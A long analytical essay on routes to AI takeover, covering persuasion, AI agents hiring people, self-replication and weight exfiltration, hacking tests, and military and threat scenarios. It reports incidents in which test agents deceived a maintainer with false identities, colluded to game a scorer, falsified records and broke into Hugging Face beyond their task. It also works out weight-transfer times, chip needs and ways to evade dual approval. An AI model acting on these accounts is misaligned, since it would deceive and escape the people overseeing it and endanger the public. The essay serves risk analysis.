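*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Giving the chatbots a hidden incentive worked nearly as well as giving them explicit psychological tactics. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, claims to authority had the strongest effect, which also wore off most slowly. This is worrying for organisations whose staff are used to following instructions from superiors.

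In these experiments, researchers didn't ask anyone to break the law, betray an employer or risk a career. Ethical rules prevent them from seriously harming participants, so there may never be controlled evidence about the acts that matter most. Uuk and colleagues rated persuasion "weakly plausible", the same as loss of control as a whole, because the evidence came from few studies or narrow settings. All of that evidence was older than the contests with debaters and canvassers.

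### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a less artificial case by accident in July 2026, while running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To measure the most the AI agents could do, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes.

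The agent researched the maintainers who decide which changes the project accepts, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run the code. One suspicious recipient opened the code in a secure environment built for the purpose.

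AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, which may have encouraged unauthorised actions. But some agents took such actions even when they had what they needed. AISI does not know how far the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent was trying to finish an exercise, so the episode is poor evidence that an AI system would seek power.

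The case is better evidence about ability, because an agent planned a deception aimed at one useful person, kept it going and adapted when it met resistance, all without specific prompting. Ordinary caution was enough to stop it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on human vigilance. A more patient agent with a better cover story might have deceived the same maintainer, or tried a hundred projects until it found a careless maintainer.

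### Agents that hire people

An AI that pays people to do tasks doesn't need a cover story. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The company's description, published by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists tasks such as collecting supplies, organising local events and recording household chores to train robots.

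Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 advertisements publicly visible on the site one day that February. Ninety-nine came through channels meant for software. Bursts of rapid posting and repeated templates suggested automation, although a person could have been directing the posting in any given case. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some advertisers wanted help with fraud or impersonation. The site labelled the advertiser as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to know whether a person or software was hiring them.

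The site was much better at attracting workers than at getting work done. It claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but only 37 of the 303 tasks were marked complete, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the post. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing there. These figures come from the site's first month, and agents could also use older freelance markets by posing as human customers.

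*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, while the user, the agent and the workers each bear only a small share of the responsibility. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) adds that no legal system recognises the AI agent as a person, so contract and labour law do not fit such hiring. A worker who sees only one errand may not know its purpose, which helps keep a harmful plan secret and means the agent does not need loyal workers.

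Yet an AI gains little access by hiring strangers for errands. A courier who delivers a parcel to a power station cannot walk into its control room. Employing the workforce that keeps chips and power stations running is also a much larger task than paying for a beer delivery.

### A few helpers against many checks

The experiments measure average effects, but an AI system seeking power would not need to persuade the average person. One administrator with the right passwords could help it more than a million petition signatures. It could hold thousands of conversations at once and concentrate on whoever seemed most lonely, indebted or angry. Christiano counts politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems would have in a takeover (Christiano and Wiblin).

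The difficulty is that searching for a traitor tends to alert everyone else. Suppose that 1% of the people in sensitive jobs would help if an AI system approached them, and that 5% would report the approach to somebody who took it seriously. If each person decides independently, then after 100 approaches:

chance of at least one helper = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance that nobody has reported it = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

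If two particular people must approve an action, the system is less likely to succeed, since the chance that both would help is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Many institutions use such rules. Banks require two signatures for large payments, and the US military does not let one person work alone on a nuclear weapon. The AI-box rules gave one gatekeeper sole power to open the box, which removed this protection.

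The percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence may be even less reliable. Two officers who receive the same forged order, or trust the same AI adviser, are likely to make the same mistake. Managers may also ignore a report of a strange message, because staff receive ordinary scams every day. Most importantly, the system does not have to ask for anything that looks like betrayal. If it requests a routine software update or a little more access to do its job, the person who agrees has nothing suspicious to report.

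A single irreversible act might need only a few helpers for an hour, but ruling a country requires soldiers, clerks and engineers to keep obeying for years, and any of them may change their minds. Opinions faded quickly in the experiments, which suggests that persuasion alone would be a weak basis for such lasting obedience unless the system had the support of an army or a government.

Rules that require several approvals also depend on those approvals coming from different people. In the AISI episode, one agent posed as several contributors, which could make a single request look like the view of a group. A maintainer who knew his colleagues personally would be hard to fool this way. But many organisations identify their staff only by accounts and passwords, and an AI system that controlled enough accounts could approve its own requests without persuading anybody.

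## Gaining power through computers and networks

An AI system that controls many accounts still runs on its developer's chips, and the developer can stop it. To act against the developer's wishes for long, it would have to go unnoticed on those chips or run somewhere else. Researchers call it *autonomous replication* when a system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help.

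In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for an obstacle that would reliably stop a population of runaway AI agents from growing and found no decisive one. Its staff thought such agents might earn money by fraud and spread over many small groups of chips that the authorities would struggle to find. The analysis concerned future agents, and most of the evidence about what real ones can do came later.

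### Weights, chips, money and access

An AI system cannot run without its weights. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone can run those models outside the developer's control. Developers usually keep their strongest models private, and a copy of one would have to leave the company as a very large file. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending that file would take about four and a half hours over a business connection at one gigabit per second, or about nine days over a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second. A developer that limits or monitors outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing the transfer.

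The copy then needs chips with enough memory to hold it. At 80 gigabytes per chip, a common size in data centres, the weights alone would fill 25 chips. The model also needs working memory, so it might take 32 chips, or four servers with eight chips each. Thousands of organisations own or rent that many, so a shortage of chips would not stop a single copy from running.

The supply of computer chips would limit how many agents could run. If 32 chips could run 100 agents at once, a million agents would need 320,000 chips, roughly as many as one of the world's largest data centres holds. A few cloud companies and AI developers own most data centres that large. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says advanced chips are scarce and subject to export restrictions, and that AI agents would need human help to get many more of them.

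A system willing to steal might find it easier to get the money to rent chips than to get a verified identity to rent them under. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 32 chips would cost about $840,000 a year, whereas American businesses lose billions of dollars a year to email fraud.

A superintelligent AI would also have to keep its access to computers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggests in the Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that a system could move to outside hardware and either pay for it or run unnoticed on a customer's account. Its original developer could then no longer shut it down. But a customer who overlooks four extra servers would probably notice four thousand on the bill, so a hidden system would become easier to detect as it grew.

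A system that stayed inside its developer's data centre would avoid most of these difficulties. The weights and chips are already there, and the company pays for the electricity. The system would need only enough control of the company's computers to run unauthorised copies of itself, and a way to keep those copies out of the records.

### What the tests measured

Britain's AISI built the best-known test of these skills, *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). It divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining model weights, money and chips, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but had trouble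 with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

Those scores gave the model ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Allowing ten attempts is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at its best, but a real system that failed at nine thefts would probably not get a tenth attempt.

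Later models succeeded far more often on replication tests, with the rate rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Even so, a system with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Uuk and colleagues reviewed only two studies of replication and found that their results conflicted.

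Hacking matters to nearly every step of a takeover, and AISI has run longer tests of this skill. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. With the same amount of processing, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

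The simulated network had no staff trying to remove the attacker, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real defenders can disconnect machines and change passwords, and a company that discovers one intrusion will look for others. But many real organisations have poor defences, and an attacker can choose its targets. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company.

### The Hugging Face incident

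Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and was supposed to be running each agent in isolation, without internet access. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

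OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it back to May, when agents in training, stuck on tasks they could not complete without the internet, found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Heavy use by the agents crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI then closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

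On July 8, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board in the store and asked for help. More than 50 others found it within a few hours. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

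The agents were trying to get passing scores on ExploitGym, which requires an agent to retrieve a secret piece of text as proof that it has broken into a program. Some of the programs turned out to have no usable flaw, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the text without breaking in. They did not use this method, because they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI had no such check in place, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

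Instead, the agents organised themselves to deceive the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, which others divided further. Some looked for agents that were close to running out of time and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own scores but might help the rest. The group reached several goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

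The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10 they found working login details users had left exposed online, and on July 11 they began running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

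The attack began to fade early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. The agents still running had found nothing that helped them fool the scorer, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. It announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

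OpenAI did not realise that its agents were involved until July 20, a week after the attack had ended. An alert on July 19 about odd activity in its own research systems had led staff to investigate. That same day, agents running on a different model found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model.

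The outside inquiry had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days on the premises and had AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

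### How much of a takeover it was

Several parts of the incident resemble what a takeover would require. Hundreds of agents found one another without permission, divided up the work and accepted individual losses for a common aim. They broke into a real company and stayed there for two days. Their successors used what they had left behind, so stopping one set of agents did not undo their work.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but the same skill would be useful against human investigators.

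Wiblin's summary of Christiano lists ambition and hostility to humans as missing from the agents. They also lacked independence. They sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, but the models ran on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could end all of the agents' activity by stopping the models. The agents had no income, and they made no plans beyond passing the test. Their organisation depended on a few coordinators and did not recover when those coordinators stopped.

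Some experts think the word "rogue" is misleading. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the hack negligence. OpenAI's own account supports much of this, since the company trained the main model to collaborate and let testing resume after the first break-in. But the argument that AI could take over requires only one careless developer with a sufficiently capable system. Lax security also does not explain why agents that recognised an attack as unethical went ahead with it.

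Other developers had similar incidents. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that three Anthropic models hacked three outside organisations during tests, and that Meta disclosed a comparable case in early August. According to The Tribune's *TechTonic*, the organisations hacked by Anthropic's models reportedly did not know it had happened. These incidents were smaller than the Hugging Face attack and, like the AISI case with the open-source maintainer, happened during tests that people had set up. They still make it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's accident. They also show that a lack of reports is poor evidence that no break-in has happened, since victims may not notice one.

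### Amodei's warning

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as putting the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

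Amodei was worried about what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027, but he wasn't predicting that one would do it. He assumed that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate, and that the swarm would be more capable than OpenAI's but about as badly misaligned. He presented the danger as a reason to slow the industry down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he offered a three-part plan for doing so and committed Anthropic to the first part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace should be slower, though someone could agree with that without believing that a swarm could build the botnet.

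Three days later, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that many security experts did not believe it. Misra told CBS News that the internet has no central switch. It consists of many separate networks, joined by millions of routers that come from different makers and run different software, so a flaw in one product does not expose the others. Its designers meant it to survive the loss of any part.

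This variety protects the internet less than it might seem, because some products are used nearly everywhere. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. No attacker was involved, and most of the internet kept working. A capable swarm could also look for flaws in many products at once, which human hackers don't have the staff to do. But to break into a thousand kinds of device, it would have to find about a thousand different flaws, and manufacturers would be fixing them as the attack became known.

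Others doubted that the swarm could find enough computing power. A traditional botnet needs very little, because each hijacked machine only runs a small program that waits for commands. An autonomous botnet also has to run an AI model. If the model runs in one data centre, the owner can shut it down, and most hijacked machines are too weak to run it.

Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports on an Anthropic research post from October 12. Anthropic tested models with 30 billion weights or fewer. The models could already do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did copy themselves across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could pool the processing power of many cheap household devices, then break into data centres to get more.

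A model with 30 billion weights takes up 30 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A home connection that would need nine days to upload the two-trillion-weight model could upload this one in a little over three hours. Fifteen hijacked televisions with two gigabytes of free memory each could hold one copy between them. They would have to pass data back and forth over the internet for every word the model produced, so it would run much more slowly than on a single data-centre chip.

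The models that can spread most easily are therefore also the least powerful. A small model might survive on cheap devices for years, but it would be much less capable than the large systems that alarmed Amodei, which would still need data centres. Anthropic's scenario depends on the small model being good enough to break into a data centre and keep control of it. Better training could narrow the gap, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from fewer weights. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports the company's estimate that small models could have the necessary skills by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

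Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and thought a company with products to sell was exaggerating somewhat. Zhengxiong Li, of the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned. Ordinary worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, stop working once people fix the flaw they exploit. Li fears a worm that could find another way in. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering but warned against treating it as a forecast, since nobody knows how likely it is.

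The objections are strong against a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027, which would require compromising almost every kind of device and network, but much weaker against a large botnet that people could not fully remove. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack would not have to reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

### Why networks are not the world

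Even Amodei's scenario mainly involves damage. A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, and countries have recovered from much larger losses. A botnet that nobody could remove would still not be a takeover as Christiano defines it.

Whoever controls a computer can read or change what is on it, or make it fail. They can also affect any physical equipment the computer operates, and an attack on power grids, water systems or banks could kill people. But disrupting a service is easier than running it. An intruder might black out a city by interfering with a few substations, whereas supplying the city requires balancing generation against demand every second and sending crews to repair fallen lines. Operators can also run some equipment by hand, and during the 2024 CrowdStrike outage technicians restored many machines in person.

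An AI system would have its own reason not to bring down the power grid, since its copies need electricity and working connections and would eventually stop running without them. It could do better by threatening limited damage, such as wiping one country's bank records, unless the government left it alone. The government might give in, but it might also treat the threat as an act of war and start disconnecting whatever the system could reach.

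Controlling networks would be most useful for influencing people. Access to officials' messages would show an AI who suspected it and who was planning a response. The AI could also quietly delay warnings, forge orders or send money to helpers for months without damaging anything. These methods still depend on people believing the messages they receive and acting on them. Officers can confirm a strange order face to face, and a minister who distrusts the telephone can send a messenger.

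People could fall back on such methods for a few days, but most could not live that way for long. Food deliveries, wages and hospital supplies all depend on computers, so a government that shut down its networks to remove an intruder would cut its own population off from them. This would give some protection to an intruder that had spread widely enough, because people might tolerate it rather than go without these things.

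## From digital reach to control that people cannot reverse

A government that tolerates an intruder in its networks still has an army and a police force, and can act later. AI systems have taken over only if they would stay in control whatever people did to remove them. That could happen because people with the means to resist had sided with the systems, because the systems controlled enough force to defeat them, or because resistance would do more harm than anyone was willing to accept.

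The main recent account is the second of Christiano's Toronto lectures. Christiano and Wiblin list hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as the advantages he sees for AI systems. According to BetaKit (2026), he extrapolated from progress since 2018 to a world with billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Such systems could take control of robots and other infrastructure as well as computers.

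The researcher Carl Shulman had given a similar list on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023. Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, summarises it as offering technology to countries that collaborate, seizing physical infrastructure through cyberattacks, building mechanical armies, threatening mutual destruction with biological weapons, and spreading copies that nobody could exterminate. Shulman assumed that the AI systems developers hope to use to police others would also want a takeover, and that all the systems would act at the same moment. This matters for every method on the list because the policing would then fail.

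### Backing one side in a human conflict

An AI system has no soldiers or voters, but it can help people who do. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that a system working against a company or government could "recruit human allies or \[…\] play off humans with conflicting goals". Soldiers obey a general because of the general's authority, so an AI without that authority could still direct them by influencing the general's orders.

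Suppose two neighbouring countries are close to war, and an AI system offers one of them better missile designs and a reliable reading of its rival's intentions. The government might accept even if it distrusts the system, for fear that the rival would accept instead. Christiano made a similar point about the risks of going without AI when other countries use it. At first the government can end the arrangement at any time. Some years later the system plans the budget, interprets the intelligence and runs the air defences, so ending the arrangement would leave the country exposed to a neighbour with an AI of its own. Ministers can still give any order, but they have good reason to avoid orders that the system would resist.

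Armed servants have controlled rulers before. In 193 AD the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors, murdered one emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder, even though it depended on Rome for its pay and food. But the new emperor lasted only about nine weeks, because the general Septimius Severus marched on the city with legions that did not depend on the Guard. Severus then dismissed the Guard.

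An AI system behind one government would have the same weakness. Any country that did not rely on it could oppose it, so this route leads to a takeover only if that government defeats everyone else or if AI systems gain a similar position in every major power. In the second case, the systems would also have to cooperate with one another rather than serve their own governments.

### Weapons and machines that already run on software

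Coups often fail because soldiers refuse to fight for them. When Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Armed drones would not give a country this protection against a coup, because whoever controls their software controls the whole force. An AI system that gained that control would not need to build any weapons.

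In Cotra's account of how this might happen, rogue agents gain control of an AI company's operations and the systems it develops next, at a time when governments and militaries may fully depend on those systems. The agents could then seize "hard power", meaning military force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes this passage as typical of a view he rejects. He thinks taking military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He considers poorly controlled AI in military settings a clear and present danger, but he expects national security officials to dismiss the more dramatic scenarios.

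Today's armed forces give good reason for Steckler's doubt. Crews still drive most tanks and load most missiles. Armies buy equipment from many manufacturers and keep some of their networks separate from the internet, so a single break-in would not give an AI system control of all of it. A small battery-powered drone can fly for perhaps half an hour before somebody has to recharge it. An AI system that captured every networked drone in a country would need technicians within about a day.

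Cotra's scenario, though, is set after militaries have come to depend on AI. In Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he typically pictured a future in which groups of people still compete economically and militarily, but it becomes less and less worthwhile for humans to do any of the fighting. If he is right, armies will remove many of the present obstacles through ordinary purchasing decisions, each of which makes sense when rivals are doing the same. The danger depends on whether armies also automate maintenance and resupply, and on how many of them use the same few models.

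### Threatening mass harm

An AI system that could not defeat an army might still make people afraid to attack it. Shulman's example is a threat of mutual destruction with biological weapons. The system would need to convince people that it could carry out the threat, that it would do so if they attacked, and that it would hold back if they left it alone. It would also need to be able to retaliate after an attack, or people could remove the threat with a surprise strike.

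The threat could work even if governments doubted that the system could carry it out. Suppose ministers see a one in ten chance that the system could kill 20 million people if attacked. Attacking it would then mean an expected two million deaths, and few governments would accept that to remove a system that had not yet killed anyone.

A system that still needed human workers would eventually destroy itself by carrying out a threat against all of humanity, but the threat could still be credible. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened a war that would have ruined both, and each took the other's threat seriously.

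Deterrence doesn't provide the power to govern. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which stops people from doing something, from what he called compellence, which makes them do something, and argued that compellence is usually harder. Nuclear weapons help protect North Korea from invasion but don't let it choose South Korea's ministers. A threat of mass harm would therefore be most useful to an AI system for gaining time to acquire allies, machines or both. It might also backfire, since an open threat against everyone would give rival governments a reason to unite.

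### One plotter or many failures

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a scenario that combines several of these routes. In it, a company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its aims, escapes the company's control, and acquires money and human helpers. Sable then secretly causes a pandemic that kills or disables many people but leaves civilisation running. The survivors give AI systems more chips to search for treatments and more robots to replace lost workers. Humanity dies out only after Sable has become much more capable and no longer needs people.

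Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. They say you can be confident that a far stronger chess player will win even though you cannot predict the moves. Their organisation had concluded a little earlier, in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

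In the story, Sable keeps people alive for as long as it needs them, which answers the objection about physical dependence. But Sable, a single system, also has to carry out a long series of secret operations without anyone exposing it in time. The chess analogy applies here only if Sable's advantage over people is as large as a chess champion's over a beginner, and if the weaker side in the real world, as in chess, cannot win by luck or by changing the rules.

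Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a quite different scenario, with no mastermind. In its first part, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as company profits or the number of reported crimes. These measures gradually diverge from what people want, and people lose the ability to correct the course through their own reasoning. In the second part, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as good behaviour brings it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few of them to go wrong. Their failures add to the disturbance, which gives other systems reason to stop following the rules, and the failures spread until they are too widespread to repair. By then society can no longer function without the automation.

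These systems fail together for a shared reason, so they do not need to agree on a plan. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that failures may be correlated across essential institutions that use the same models or infrastructure. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even if every part seems to be working as intended. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but in Christiano's essay the gradual kind creates the conditions for the sudden kind.

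By November 2026 Christiano was giving more attention to swarms of agents inside AI companies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases him as saying that humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the one at Hugging Face if the agents were several generations more advanced. In Mowshowitz's account of how such an incident could grow, agents with a very hard task may do best by taking control of the process that grades them. To keep that control they have to avoid discovery, which may lead them to compromise the whole company and eventually to seize power outside it so that nobody can undo what they have done.

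Mowshowitz suspects that many people do not believe this last part, and he gives several ways the process could stop. Agents might get their reward and lose interest in further control, or judge the risk too great to start. People might also notice while the damage was still easy to repair. All of these seem possible, and the argument for a takeover depends on none of them happening every time.

The best defence depends on which account is right. Catching Sable before it escaped would have prevented everything that followed. In the 2019 essay, removing any single system would not help, but people would be safer if they had kept the ability to run hospitals, farms and power grids without AI.

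### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes taken control of much larger populations while relying on them for food and labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, examined three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with at most a few thousand men.

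Kokotajlo argued that these men had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but that neither advantage was enormous. They also began with little knowledge of the places they conquered and often fought among themselves. He concluded that a takeover by an AI with a small share of the world's resources is less implausible than people tend to think.

The conquistadors relied heavily on local allies. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in, and he returned with tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers. The allies were pursuing their own interests and had no reason to expect three centuries of Spanish rule. Throughout those centuries indigenous people grew most of the food and did much of the mining. They greatly outnumbered the Spaniards, who would have starved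 without them, but they never managed to withdraw their labour everywhere at once. The comparison is most useful for showing that rulers can depend on their subjects for a very long time without having to obey them.

Disease is the most obvious difference. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. An earlier epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca ruler and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. After critics raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Albuquerque's conquests show that disease was not always necessary, but he took ports rather than empires, and he had ships with heavy guns. The Spaniards also brought steel swords, armour and horses. An AI system would start with no weapons and would have to capture them, design them or find allies who had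 them.

The conquistadors could also live on food from any village, while a large AI system needs chips that only a few factories can make. People build and train AI systems and keep them in buildings where they can switch off the power, but nobody in Mexico had that kind of control over the Spaniards. People have these advantages over AI systems at least to begin with, and they have had decades of warnings.

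Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, only four of whom are known to have survived. Three successes show that such conquests can happen, but to know how often they do, we would also have to count failed expeditions like Narváez's.

### What it would take to kill everyone

RAND, an American research institute that has long studied nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. In it, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They then tried to disprove it by working through scenarios for nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

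They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the three cases, but they could not rule it out either. They judged that even a war using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. Disease was harder to dismiss, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000, many of them in remote places, and causing extinction would then require finding them. Making the planet uninhabitable with powerful greenhouse gases would require producing the gases on a vast industrial scale, which people would have time to notice.

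Vermeer and his colleagues identified four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after nobody was left to maintain it.

A takeover requires much less than extinction does. AI systems could rule people without aiming to kill them, and could rely on them for maintenance, as the Spaniards relied on the people of Mexico. RAND's doubts about extinction are only weak evidence against a takeover, but they do count against any scenario in which AI systems kill everyone before the systems can maintain themselves.

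The requirement that extinction be a goal may also be too strict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity as a side effect of using the planet for something else, as builders destroy an anthill without having anything against ants. A system that had already taken over could do this slowly, and nobody could stop it. So the probability of extinction depends a lot on whether a takeover comes first.

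### Switching it off

The most common reply to these scenarios is that people could switch the machines off. They clearly could if the system were in one data centre, and this is how OpenAI stopped the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But to switch off AI systems that were taking over, people would have to realise what was happening, agree to act, reach every copy that mattered, and be able to cope with the consequences of the shutdown.

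People may find it difficult to realise that things are going wrong because, as Christiano said in his third lecture, AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Good behaviour in a test is therefore incomplete evidence of what a system will do in use. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he adds that companies' risk assessment is probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. People would also need to notice quickly. Christiano described a case in which AI went from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which is less time than many governments take to pass a law.

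Even a correct alarm might not persuade enough people. If a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, Christiano said, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. An ordinary person could not easily tell whether AI had caused the crisis or whether politicians or technology companies were abusing AI for their own ends. Governments have invented emergencies before to take more power, so such suspicion would often be reasonable, and the AI would only need to spread it.

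Agreement between countries would be harder still. Christiano is especially worried that the United States might decide further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. It would then have to choose between continuing work it considered dangerous and stopping while the adversary went on. He also told Patel that if developers held back a powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance it would leak or be stolen. A pause without better security could therefore make the next shutdown harder, because more groups would have to take part.

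A shutdown that reached nearly every copy might still fail. Removing 99.9% of one million AI agents would leave 1,000. If the survivors could double their number every month, there would be a million again in ten months. They could do this only if they found enough chips, so people would have to spend years guarding chips after the shutdown, for as long as any copy of the weights survived. Policing small models would be much harder than policing ones that need large data centres.

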